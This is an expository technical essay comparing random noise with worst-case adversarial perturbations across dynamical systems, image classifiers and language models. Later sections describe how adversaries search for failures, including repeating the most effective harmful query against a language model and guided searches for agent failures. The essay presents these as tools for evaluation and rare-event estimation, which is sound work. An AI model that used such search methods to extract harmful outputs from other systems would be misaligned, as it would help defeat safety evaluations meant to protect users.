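The chance that a random push takes the system over the edge never reaches 50%, because half of all directions lead away from the edge. This system withstands pushes 43 times as large under the quantile criterion with α at 1% as under the worst-case criterion.

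An assessor who gave the system 100,000 random pushes of size 20 would have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. Morr and colleagues sampled that many starting points at each parameter setting, but their example systems have only two or three dimensions. They warn that the number needed to map a basin grows exponentially with dimension.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the general result for classifiers, where the edge separates pictures with one label from pictures with another. If the edge is flat and there are d dimensions, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the worst push to change the label. This factor gives only the order of magnitude. In the example, √d is 100, and a random push 100 times as large as the worst push crosses the edge about one time in six.

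They also considered an adversary who can choose any push within a random subspace of m dimensions. Such a subspace captures about m/d of the squared length of any fixed direction, including the one that leads straight to the edge, so the shortest push that crosses is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one without this restriction. With m = 100 and d = 10,000, the adversary needs a push of about 10, while a random push of that size would cross less than once in 10²³ attempts. An adversary with access to a small part of a system can be far more dangerous than noise that affects all of it.

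### How flat real boundaries are

Fawzi and colleagues extend both results to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, which they measure by the largest balls that fit against the boundary on either side. The condition is demanding, since for a random push in the 10,000-dimension example the balls must have a radius at least 50,000 times the distance to the edge. It is sufficient for the proof, but the result may hold without it.

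To test the prediction, they measured the shortest label-changing push in random subspaces for four image classifiers. Even when the subspace had a hundredth of the dimensions, the average was within 10% of the predicted √(d/m). They also drew two-dimensional slices in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several labels met, but they did not measure the curvature directly.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked in the other direction, estimating the distance to the edge from the error rate under noise. If the boundary is flat, a 1% error rate under Gaussian noise means the edge is 2.33 standard deviations away, using the noise's standard deviation in a single dimension. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 dimensions. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension causes 1% errors, the nearest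 error is about 0.23 away from the original picture, while a typical noisy picture is 5.54 away. This relationship held approximately for most of the pictures they tested, on several classifiers. The adversarially trained classifier deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than a flat boundary would imply.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem about Gaussian noise that limits how far a configuration already displaced by noise can typically be from the edge, whatever the edge's shape. Suppose that noise with a typical size of 20 in 10,000 dimensions dislodges a system 3 times in 10 million. At least half of the displaced configurations must then lie within about 1 of the outside of the basin. A flat edge gives exactly this distance, and no other shape with the same failure rate gives a longer one. In many dimensions, then, even a very low failure rate under noise leaves most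 displaced configurations close to failure.

More recent measurements qualify the assumption that the boundary is flat. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 pictures for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. They followed up to 50 such directions per picture and found that the distance to the boundary grows slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so the weak spot is a broad region. The boundary curved more within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random ones, and adversarial training flattened it. Flatness is therefore a better approximation for random noise than for the directions an adversary would use.

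The worst push can also be easy to find. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies untrained convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, with random weights. It proves that one step of gradient descent, which follows the slope of the network's output, changes the network's decision with probability at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step is only about 1/√d of the input's length, which is essentially as short as possible. The proof covers networks with smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers.

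### Distance, noise and the number of edges

The threshold depends on how distance is measured. Morr and colleagues use Euclidean distance, but note that it may not suit systems whose variables are of different kinds. The pendulum has an angle and a speed, and changing the units of speed changes the threshold and can change which push is smallest. Basin stability avoids this problem because it needs no measure of distance.

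Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out how the factor of √d changes under other assumptions. When the size of a push is measured by the largest change to any one coordinate, as in the tests that limited each color value, the factor is still of order √d for a flat boundary facing in a random direction. But if the classifier's decision depends on only one coordinate, the problem is effectively one-dimensional, and random noise needs to be larger than the worst push only by a factor that does not depend on d.

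The factor also shrinks when the noise is stronger along the line to the edge than in other directions. In the 10,000-dimension example, noise that is equally strong in every direction has 0.01% of its variance along that line. If that share were 1%, random noise would need to be only about 10 times as large as the worst push, instead of 100 times. Someone who tests a system with evenly spread noise can therefore overestimate how well it will withstand accidents that tend to push it toward the edge.

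A basin can also have many edges. *The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) analyzes a ring of n oscillators, each with a phase (an angle) that adjusts toward those of its two neighbors. In the synchronized arrangement, which is stable, all phases are equal. In other stable arrangements, the phase advances steadily around the ring, completing one or more full turns. The system leaves the synchronized arrangement's basin when a push first moves two neighbors half a turn apart.

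The worst push turns two neighbors a quarter turn each in opposite directions and leaves the rest alone. Its size is π/√2, or about 2.2, however large the ring. A push in a random direction typically has to reach about (π/2)√(n/log n) to leave the basin, which is about 52 for 10,000 oscillators. This is 23 times the worst push, while the factor for a single flat edge is 100. The ring's factor is smaller because its basin has 20,000 flat edges at the same distance, two for each pair of neighbors, and a random push has to cross only one of them.

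The ring also shows how strongly basin stability depends on the distribution of pushes. With 10,000 oscillators, random pushes of size 20 almost never dislodge the synchronized arrangement, so its basin stability is nearly 100%. If the push resets every phase at random, the ring returns to synchrony only about 1.4% of the time. Nearly all of the basin's volume lies far from the attractor, and a straight line outward in almost any direction leaves and re-enters the basin infinitely many times. Groisman's proof of these results about the basin's shape requires a force between neighbors that keeps growing until they are half a turn apart. The results remain unproved for the more common sine-shaped force.

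### Fractal and riddled basins

Some basins have fractal boundaries, which stay intricate at every magnification. Such a boundary has no tangent plane, so the second stage of Klinshov and colleagues' search fails. They suggest instead taking random steps along the boundary and keeping those that reduce the distance, but they have not established when this works.

Basin stability is less affected by fractal boundaries. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with four main attractors and a fractal boundary, starting from 1,000 random configurations and varying the numerical precision. Individual runs ended at different attractors when the precision changed, but most of the estimated probabilities of reaching each attractor stayed within one standard error of the most precise result, because errors in individual runs largely canceled out.

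In a riddled basin, every neighborhood of every point in the basin, however small, contains a positive volume of points from which the system does not return, so the stability threshold is zero. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) describes this in an ecological model with two attractors, where the chance of ending at the other attractor is above zero at any distance from the first. Yet in an example that Schultz and colleagues studied, the share of nearby points that return approaches 100% closer to the attractor, so basin stability approaches 1 as pushes become smaller, while the worst-case score stays at 0.

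*Basins of Attraction* (2025), a catalogue of basin types, distinguishes globally riddled basins, where some paths lead to another attractor or to infinity, from the milder locally riddled basins, where paths that leave the attractor's neighborhood eventually come back. A locally riddled system can still satisfy a definition that requires only eventual convergence, but not one that requires the system to stay near its target.

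Riddling also makes both measures hard to compute. In Schultz and colleagues' example, changing the numerical precision shifted estimates of basin stability by up to 50%, and the estimates became reasonably steady only for samples close to the attractor. A tiny push can dislodge the system, but an adversary has the same difficulty choosing one, because it must know the configuration and its dynamics precisely enough to predict where each push leads.

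## Pushes that keep coming

After a single push, a system has the rest of its time to recover. If pushes keep coming, each one acts before the system has recovered from the last, and small ones can add up. For example, subtracting 0.01 on every pass eventually carried the square-root estimate past zero, because the loop's strongest correction was less than 0.01. Under a steady push, a system escapes if the push is larger than the strongest correction it makes on the way out, and the distance to the edge affects only how long escape takes.

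### The strongest pressure a system can withstand

The intensity of attraction is a worst-case measure of this idea. It is the largest limit on the strength of pushes that keeps a system starting at its attractor inside its basin, however long or well timed the sequence of pushes. Yu and Wang (2026) report in *From Flows to Maps* that the mathematician Richard McGehee defined it in 1988 for systems that move in steps, and that Kate Meyer and McGehee extended it in 2022 to systems that move continuously.

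*Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) sorts 22 measures of resilience by the kind of perturbation each covers. It puts basin stability with the measures for displaced starting points. It puts intensity with the measures for perturbations that vary over time, along with the expected escape time, which assumes random pushes. This grouping separates one push from many, but does not distinguish worst-case pushes from random ones.

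Intensity is easy to calculate in one dimension. Suppose the configuration is a single number x, which changes at the rate x − x³ when nothing disturbs it. The system has stable resting points at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0, so the basin of the attractor at 1 contains every positive number. Between 0 and 1, the system moves back toward 1, and it moves fastest at x = 1/√3 (about 0.577), where its speed is 2/(3√3) (about 0.385).

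An adversary that pushes toward 0 with a strength of at most 0.38 can never get past the point where the system moves back faster than the adversary can push it. If the adversary keeps pushing as hard as it can, the system settles at about 0.63 until the pushing stops. With a strength of 0.4, the adversary moves the system from 1 to 0 in about 17 units of time. The strength that separates these two outcomes is about 0.385.

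This limit is a speed, so it isn't directly comparable to the stability threshold, which is a distance (here, 1). If the pushes come as separate kicks, the largest safe kick depends on the interval between them. Yu and Wang prove that this critical kick size, divided by the interval, approaches the intensity as the interval shrinks. In the example, the ratio is 0.3815 for kicks every 0.4 units of time and 0.3847 for kicks every 0.1 units.

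A system's speed of recovery from a tiny displacement is a poor guide to its intensity. Yu and Wang give a family of systems that have an attractor at 0 and an edge at η, and move back toward 0 at speed x − x²/η. They all recover equally fast very close to 0, but their intensity is η/4, which can be arbitrarily small.

In more than one dimension, the adversary must also choose a direction at every moment. Yu and Wang calculated the intensity of a damped oscillator with two resting positions, whose restoring force follows the same formula, x − x³. The most effective push changes direction with the oscillation, much as someone pumps a swing, and a strength of about 0.143 is enough for escape. A general-purpose search over push schedules found no escape below 0.151, so a failed search does not prove that a system is safe at that strength. With less friction (a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.5),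 a strength of about 0.062 is enough.

A regular background oscillation can also help the adversary. Yu and Wang added a slow one, 0.3 cos(t/4), to the speed in the one-dimensional example. It averages to zero over time, but it lowers the intensity from 0.385 to about 0.157 because the adversary can push while the oscillation is also moving the system toward the edge.

### Random pushes of limited size

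Now suppose the pushes are random but still cannot exceed a limit. If the limit is below the intensity, Yu and Wang's theorem guarantees that no possible run leaves the basin, whatever the distribution and whether or not the pushes are independent. If the limit is above the intensity and a technical condition holds, as it does in the example, some finite sequence of allowed pushes leads out of the basin.

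Random pushes may never follow such a sequence. For instance, every push might happen to point away from the edge. Escape has a positive probability if the pushes are independent, pushes of every size and direction within the limit can occur, and the escape route still works when each push changes slightly. Escape is eventually certain if the next push depends only on the current configuration and, from every configuration the system can reach, the probability of escape within a fixed number of steps N is at least some fixed p > 0. The mean escape time is then at most N/p steps.

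Yu and Wang tested the one-dimensional example for 200 units of time, with a kick every 0.1 units. They compared three ways of choosing the kicks. In the first, every kick was the largest allowed and pointed toward the edge. In the second, each kick had a 90% chance of being this worst kick and was otherwise uniformly random within the limit. In the third, all kicks were uniformly random.

| Limit as a share of the threshold | Every kick worst | 90% of kicks worst | All kicks uniform |
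|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 100% | never escapes | 0 | 0 |
| 102.5% | escapes after 223 kicks | 0.006% | below 10⁻¹² |
| 105% | escapes after 151 kicks | 8.4% | below 10⁻¹² |
| 110% | escapes after 101 kicks | 99.9% | below 10⁻¹² |
| 120% | escapes after 66 kicks | about 100% | below 10⁻¹² |

At 20% above the threshold, an adversary needs only 66 kicks to expel the system, while 2,000 uniformly random kicks have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so. The system would therefore pass any practical random test, although it fails the worst-case criterion. It would also fail a random test that ran forever, because such kicks meet the conditions for eventual escape in this example.

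The interval between kicks matters much more for random pushes than for an adversary's. At 5% above the threshold, the mixture with 90% worst kicks expels the system with probability 61% if kicks come every 0.2 units of time, 8.4% if they come every 0.1 units and 0.08% if they come every 0.05 units, though the limit per unit of time is almost the same in each case. An adversary's kicks all point the same way, so twice as many kicks of half the size have nearly the same effect. In the mixture, the average kick is 90% of the limit, which is below the threshold here. Escape therefore depends on runs of above-average kicks, which become less likely when kicks are smaller and more frequent.

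### How weak noise finds a way out

Noise often has no sharp limit. The standard model adds a random term to the example:

dx = (x − x³)dt + √ε dW.

Here dW is a normally distributed random increment with mean zero and variance dt, independent from one moment to the next, and ε sets the strength of the noise. A normal distribution has no largest value, so no guarantee can cover every run. Around 1970, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a theory that describes what happens when ε is small. *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (Yan, 2026) derives it from the probability of a single small step.

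Write b(x) for the undisturbed speed, here x − x³. If the system moves at speed v for a short time Δt, the noise must supply the difference, v − b(x). The probability density of this is proportional to

exp(−(v − b(x))²Δt/2ε).

Noise in separate intervals is independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The probability of staying close to a whole path is therefore roughly exp(−S/ε), where

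S = ½∫(v − b(x))² dt

is the cost of the path. Following the undisturbed motion costs nothing, but every path out of the basin has to go against that motion for a while.

When ε is small, a path with slightly higher action is far less likely, so the path with the lowest action dominates. The quasi-potential of a configuration is the lowest action needed to reach it from the attractor, however long the path takes. If V is the lowest quasi-potential on the basin's edge, the mean escape time grows like exp(V/ε). More precisely, ε times the logarithm of the mean escape time approaches V as ε shrinks to zero. This holds from any starting point in the basin, because the system settles near its attractor long before it escapes.

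In the example, some algebra gives the cheapest path. The expression inside the integral splits into two parts:

½(v − b)² = ½(v + b)² − 2vb.

Over any path from 1 to 0, the second part adds up to 2∫₀¹(x − x³)dx = 0.5. The first part is never negative, and it is zero if v = −b at every moment. The minimizing path is therefore the reverse of the system's return to its attractor, and V = 0.5. This path would take infinitely long, since the system barely moves near either end, but finite-time paths can come arbitrarily close to 0.5.

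The exponential factor in the mean escape time is exp(0.5/ε). It is about 22,000 at ε = 0.05 and about 4.9 × 10⁸ at ε = 0.025, so halving ε squares it. These figures leave out the multiplier in front of the exponential, called the prefactor, which Freidlin–Wentzell theory does not give. An older formula by the physicist Hendrik Kramers includes the prefactor for one-dimensional systems. Nolting and Abbott (2015) state this formula in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* for the mean time to reach the other attractor. Here the prefactor is 2π/√2, or about 4.4, so the mean time is roughly 98,000 units at ε = 0.05 and 2.2 billion at ε = 0.025.

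The same theory explains why coin-flip pushes of 0.01 practically never dislodge the square-root loop. Measured per pass, the loop's barrier V is 0.008 and the variance of the pushes is 0.0001, so the exponent is 80 and the mean waiting time is more than 10³⁴ passes.

Recovery speed is also a poor guide to how easily noise can push a system out of a stable state. Nolting and Abbott studied a model lake that can settle at a low or high phosphorus level. It recovers faster from a tiny disturbance at the low level, but the barrier to leaving the high level is about 30% larger. In a typical simulation, the lake spent more time at the high level.

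### The adversary's route

The cost S also has a meaning without any noise. Suppose an adversary pushes with strength u, so that the system moves at speed b(x) + u. The cost of its path is then

½∫u² dt,

or half the total squared push. Yuan, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal control for sampling the transition path process and estimating rates*, treat escape as this kind of control problem, with the push as the thing to choose. An adversary that pays for the square of its push, and wants to get the system out as cheaply as possible, chooses the same path that dominates rare random escapes.

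The theory also predicts where random escapes occur. Yan explains that as ε approaches zero, so does the probability that the system leaves anywhere except near the point on the edge that takes the least effort to reach. Weak noise rarely gets the system out, but when it does, the system has almost always followed the adversary's route. Records of accidental failures can therefore help locate the weak spot an adversary would use, though with weak noise there may be few failures to study.

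The easiest route may be curved. Yan describes a two-dimensional double well, the Maier–Stein model, in which a parameter β adds a swirling force without moving the attractors or the saddle point between them. The straight path to the saddle point takes the same amount of pushing for every β, but once β exceeds 3, a curved path takes less.

The match between noise and adversary is exact only in the limit of weak noise. With stronger noise, most escapes can follow a route that takes more pushing, if there are many more ways to follow it. Yan cites research on turbulence in a fluid between two moving plates, where the rare transitions observed did not follow the path that takes the least pushing.

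An adversary with a limit on its total squared push also behaves differently from one with a limit on its strength. On the path in the example that needs the least total squared push, the push is always twice the system's restoring speed, so it peaks at about 0.77. An adversary limited to a strength of 0.4 cannot follow this path. It can instead push at 0.4 for 17 units of time, but its total squared push is then nearly three times the minimum.

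Yu and Wang point out that intensity and the quasi-potential need not determine each other, and the two measures can even rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose a second system has a basin four times as wide, with half the restoring speed at corresponding points. Its intensity is 0.19, half that of the original. But the barrier V is twice the area under the speed curve, so it doubles from 0.5 to 1. At ε = 0.05, this raises the exponential factor from 22,000 to 4.9 × 10⁸. The second system is therefore much safer from weak noise, but a steady push of 0.2 drives it out of its basin, while the original would easily withstand that push.

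### Rare accidents and easy attacks

One argument in AI safety uses large deviations, the theory of exponentially rare events, to estimate how difficult adversarial attacks are. Suppose a dealer buys 100 used cars, each with an independent 10% chance of a hidden defect. The chance that all of them are defective is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The "surprise", the natural logarithm of one over this probability, is about 230, or 2.3 per car. As the number of cars grows, the chance of total failure falls exponentially while the surprise grows in proportion to the number of cars. In this argument, the surprise measures what an adversary has to supply, so a system whose accidental failures become exponentially rarer should also become steadily harder to attack.

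This is right if the adversary has to cause each failure separately and each takes the same effort, since sabotaging 100 cars takes 100 times as much effort as sabotaging one. In the double-well example, however, the surprise is the effort of the easiest attack divided by ε. Halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 doubles the surprise, from about 10 to about 20, which makes accidental failure far less likely. It doesn't make the system harder to attack, because the adversary's easiest plan still takes an effort of 0.5 and a steady push still needs a strength of 0.385.

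The surprise also doesn't set a minimum on the adversary's effort. If sellers know which cars are defective and offer the dealer only those, all 100 can be defective without any sabotage. Likewise, an off switch that nobody presses by accident adds nothing to the rate of accidental failure, but an adversary can stop the system by pressing it once. In both cases the adversary has knowledge or access that the random model leaves out.

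The claim that difficulty grows in proportion also depends on which of the adversary's actions count as work. If the adversary can only draw outcomes at random and keep the worst, it needs about 10¹⁰⁰ draws to find the case where every car is defective, and each extra car multiplies that number by ten.

### A time horizon and a common class

Unbounded noise eventually pushes the double-well system out of its basin with probability one, however small ε is. A definition that requires a system to stay near its target forever would exclude this system and every other that such noise can push out of its basin, so the definition needs a time horizon.

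When noise is weak, the escape time approximately follows an exponential distribution. At ε = 0.05, where the mean time to reach the other attractor is about 98,000 units, the chance of reaching it is about 1% within 1,000 units and about 64% within 100,000. If reaching the other attractor counts as failure and α is 5%, the system meets the quantile criterion over the shorter horizon but not the longer one. At ε = 0.025, the chance over the longer horizon is about 1 in 22,000.

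The horizon must also leave enough time for the system to converge. From most starting points in the basin, the undisturbed double-well system gets close to 1 within a few units of time. At ε = 0.05, horizons from about ten units to a few thousand are long enough for convergence and short enough for escape to be unlikely. Over these horizons, it makes sense to describe the system as tending toward its target. Stronger noise shrinks this range. At ε = 0.5 the exponential factor is only 2.7, so there is hardly any time between convergence and escape.

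An adversary's success can also depend on how long it has to act. With unlimited time, any strength above 0.385 is enough, but Yu and Wang's results imply that an adversary with ten units of time needs a strength of about 0.42.

The example also shows that a weak adversary can be less dangerous than noise. At ε = 0.05, the noise's average push over one unit of time has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and it exceeds 0.38 toward the edge in only about one unit in 22. This noise still expels the system eventually, while an adversary limited to 0.38 never does. An adversary limited to 0.4 needs only 17 units of time to expel the system, which makes it far more dangerous than the noise over any ordinary horizon.

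A fair comparison therefore needs the same class of perturbations for the adversary and the noise. If the adversary could use every push that the noise could produce, it would always win, so that class is too broad. It is more useful to hold the noise to the adversary's limit. This is often realistic because physical noise is often bounded, as Yu and Wang note. If the shared limit is below 0.385, the double-well system is safe from both. Just above 0.385, the adversary succeeds within tens of units of time, while random pushes may take longer than any relevant time horizon.

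## Perturbations chosen by a searching adversary

A worst-case criterion assumes that if a harmful perturbation exists, the adversary will use it. Real adversaries have to find one first, so how dangerous they are depends on how many perturbations they can test and what they know about the system, including what they can observe while it runs.

### The best of k draws

Suppose a random perturbation makes a system fail with probability p, and an adversary has a copy of the system to practice on. It draws k perturbations independently, tries each on the copy, and uses the most harmful one on the real system. The search comes up empty only if all k draws are harmless, so the adversary succeeds with probability

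1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for k = 100 tests, 63% for k = 10,000 and 99.3% for k = 50,000. A 95% chance requires about 3/p tests, or 30,000 here.

The same formula gives the chance that a system fails at least once in k random perturbations during ordinary use, but there the failure is one bad run among thousands of good ones. The adversary makes all its harmless draws on the copy and applies only the harmful one to the real system. Without a copy, it has to test on the real system, whose operators may notice thousands of failed attempts before one succeeds.

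An adversary that searches k random draws and picks one makes any given perturbation at most k times as likely as it would be in a single draw. The adversary therefore can't lower the expected score below the average over the worst 1/k of cases.

Perturbations often differ in how reliably they work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow for this by giving each query to a language model its own probability of producing a harmful answer. The chance of at least one such answer from n queries is then

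1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

An adversary that can repeat its best query benefits when some queries are more likely to work than others. Suppose one query in 10,000 works half the time and each of the others works one time in a million. A query drawn at random works about once in 20,000 attempts, but an adversary that has found the best query and repeats it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

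Jones and colleagues forecast how effective the best query will be in a set far larger than the one they tested. They estimate the probability that each tested query works, fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, and extrapolate it. For requests about making dangerous substances, 86% of their forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts don't cover an adversary that changes its queries in response to the model's answers.

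Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) makes the general point with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that a single draw exceeds 4 is 0.0032%, or about 1 in 31,600. Garrabrant gives this chance as about 0.006%, which is actually the chance that a draw is more than 4 away from zero in either direction. The largest of 1,000 draws exceeds 4 about 3% of the time, the largest of 22,000 about half the time, and the largest of 100,000 about 96% of the time.

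Garrabrant adds that any optimization has this effect, not only adversarial optimization. An engineer who picks the highest-scoring of 100,000 designs may well pick one whose score comes from a rare measurement error, even though nobody wanted the design to fail.

Intensive search also magnifies small differences in what the searcher wants. In Garrabrant's second example, a searcher draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one farthest from 0.499. With 10 numbers, the result is in the upper half about 51% of the time. With 10,000, it is in the lower half only about once in a billion times. If the searcher instead wants the number farthest from 0.501, the outcome barely changes with 10 numbers but moves from near 1 to near 0 with 10,000.

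### Search that learns from its tests

Drawing perturbations independently is a poor way to search, because the results of earlier tests don't affect later draws. An adversary can do much better if it can see how close the system came to failing in a test.

In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions and a flat edge at distance 1, a random push of size 2 crosses the edge less than once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. An adversary that can measure the distance from any configuration to the edge can measure once at the start and once after a tiny nudge along each coordinate. The changes in distance give the direction straight to the edge, so after 10,001 measurements a push barely larger than 1 is enough. If the system is a neural network and the adversary has its weights, it can calculate all 10,000 slopes in a single backward pass. Curved edges require repeated steps, as in the search for the stability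 threshold.

An adversary has no gradient to follow when a test only shows success or failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got around this by training a second network to predict failures. Their agents drove a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, or kept a simulated humanoid standing, where failure meant falling. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learned from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. The adversary then drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

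For the median of five driving agents, random testing took 1,000 episodes on average to find a collision, while the guided search took 5. For the humanoid, random testing took 110,000 episodes on average to find a failure, and the guided search took 33. A random test of the humanoid lasting 300,000 episodes, longer than its whole training, would still have found no failures about one time in 15. The adversary could choose only from starting conditions that the agent might also have met at random, so the perturbation class was the same in both tests and the difference in results came entirely from how the conditions were selected.

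The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in similar situations. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent.

Finding a failure and measuring how often failures happen require different searches. An adversary that knew the probability of failure from every starting condition could cause a failure fastest by repeating the worst condition. An estimate also has to cover conditions that are less dangerous but more common. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from drawing each condition in proportion to its original probability times the square root of its probability of failure, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Using the learned predictor in place of the true probabilities, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the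 humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

### Failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of measuring much rarer events. They used very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or word fragment) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

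Two of the methods use the model's gradients to search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for having searched. One chooses each input token independently, while the other changes one token at a time and accounts for interactions between tokens. The other two methods instead run the model on ordinary text and extrapolate from its internal activity. The better of these splits each of 65,000 internal states into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial states.

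If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table shows the average losses.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from recombined states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, tokens independent | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
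| Search, tokens interacting | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Search gave the best estimates for every model, but they were still not very accurate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low. Wu and Hilton also used known true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do for a failure whose frequency is unknown.

They still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because search can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

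The example also shows that a worst-case criterion can differ greatly from the threat a real adversary poses. A machine that shuts down on receiving one particular 256-bit password fails the criterion if the class includes all passwords. Yet an adversary would need about 10⁷⁷ guesses to find that password, unless it had stolen it. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of Wu and Hilton's work at the Alignment Research Center, gives a related reason for measuring very rare failures: they can become common when someone chooses the inputs.

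In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison without the adjustment and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They added a method called splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For instance, a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the step before. Splitting keeps the model's internal states that come closest to producing the token and varies them to reach the next step.

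Splitting had a lower loss than recombined states for all three models when the measure treated overestimates and underestimates about equally on a logarithmic scale. Recombined states did better when the measure penalized underestimates much more heavily, because that method tends to overestimate. An assessor worried about adversaries may prefer recombined states for the same reason. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that outperforms sampling without drawing samples, but only for wide, untrained networks.

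### Committing in advance or reacting

An adversary may be able to watch the system and respond, as well as search beforehand. Computer scientists call an adversary "oblivious" if it fixes all its choices before the system starts, and "adaptive" if it makes each choice after seeing what the system has done so far. Plainer names are "committed" and "reactive".

An adversary that reacts to the system and one that fixes its perturbations in advance are equally strong against a deterministic system that they know fully, such as the Game of Life, because the reactive adversary can work out all its responses beforehand. If it doesn't know the starting configuration, watching the system can help, because the system's behavior reveals where it started.

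Once the system makes random choices of its own, no such list exists. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pages of data, numbered 0 and 1, and a cache (a fast memory) that holds one of them. An adversary requests one page at a time and wants as many misses as possible, where a miss is a request for the page not in the cache. After each miss, the computer randomly picks which page the cache will hold next.

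A reactive adversary sees which page is in the cache and always asks for the other, so every request misses. A committed adversary gets n misses in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for 20 requests.

A committed adversary can still do better than chance. Chen and colleagues give the probability of a miss as one half, but this holds only for the first request and for requests that follow a miss. A hit leaves the cache unchanged, so the page just requested is more likely than not to be in the cache. The adversary should therefore alternate between 0 and 1. If h is the chance that one request hits, the chance that the next one hits is (1 − h)/2, and repeating this step brings the chance to one third. In the long run, two thirds of requests miss, and no other fixed list gives a higher miss rate.

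| How requests are chosen | Long-run share that miss |
|---|---|
| At random | 1/2 |
| By a committed adversary | 2/3 |
| By a reactive adversary | 1 |

If the computer instead always kept the page it had just fetched, it would be deterministic, and every request in the same alternating list would miss. Randomizing therefore protects the computer from a committed adversary but not from a reactive one. Randomizing also stops helping if the adversary can predict the random choices. Most programs take their random numbers from a deterministic generator, so the system is deterministic to an adversary who knows the generator's starting value.

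In other problems, too, randomization helps little when the adversary can react to the random choices. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes a search tree that stays shallow because each item gets a random priority on insertion. A reactive adversary can insert the items in order, deleting and reinserting each one until its priority is lower than all the earlier ones. The tree then becomes a single long chain, which is slow to search. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) studies algorithms that must produce new strings from an unknown language after seeing examples. Against a committed adversary, the best randomized algorithm covers 1 − 1/e of the language, or about 63%, by the paper's measure of density. This is more than any deterministic algorithm can guarantee, but the advantage disappears if the adversary can react. More generally, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues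 proved in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* that deterministic algorithms can efficiently simulate randomized ones against an adaptive adversary, so randomizing gains little.

An adversary's choices can sometimes match a random outcome by accident, even if they come from a fixed list. Suppose a system flips a coin, then uses one of the adversary's choices after heads but two after tails. If the list is "1, 0", the last choice used is 1 after heads and 0 after tails. It always matches the coin, though the adversary never saw the flip. Chen and colleagues therefore track how many choices from the list each random branch has used.

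The score S(x, w) treats w as a sequence of perturbations, which is enough for a committed adversary. For a reactive adversary, w must be a rule that gives the next perturbation for every possible history. If the system randomizes, the score must also be an expected value over its random choices.

### Whether the perturber belongs to the system

So far the adversary has been outside the system. This is harder to justify under Flint's definition, which applies to physically closed systems that contain both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. An adversary with its own target might belong inside the system.

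Suppose the square-root loop runs without its stopping rule, while a second program tries to bring the estimate to 1 by adding or subtracting up to 0.01 on every pass. If the second program is outside the system, its changes are perturbations. The target is still the square root of two, but the loop fails to reach it because its corrections are too weak to overcome repeated changes of 0.01 in the same direction.

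If the second program is inside the system, its changes are part of the system's own motion. The combined system reaches 1 from every starting estimate between −22 and 22, and it returns to 1 if someone moves the estimate within that range. It is an optimizing system with a target of 1 by Flint's definition. Switching off the second program is now a perturbation, and it sends the estimate back to the square root of two.

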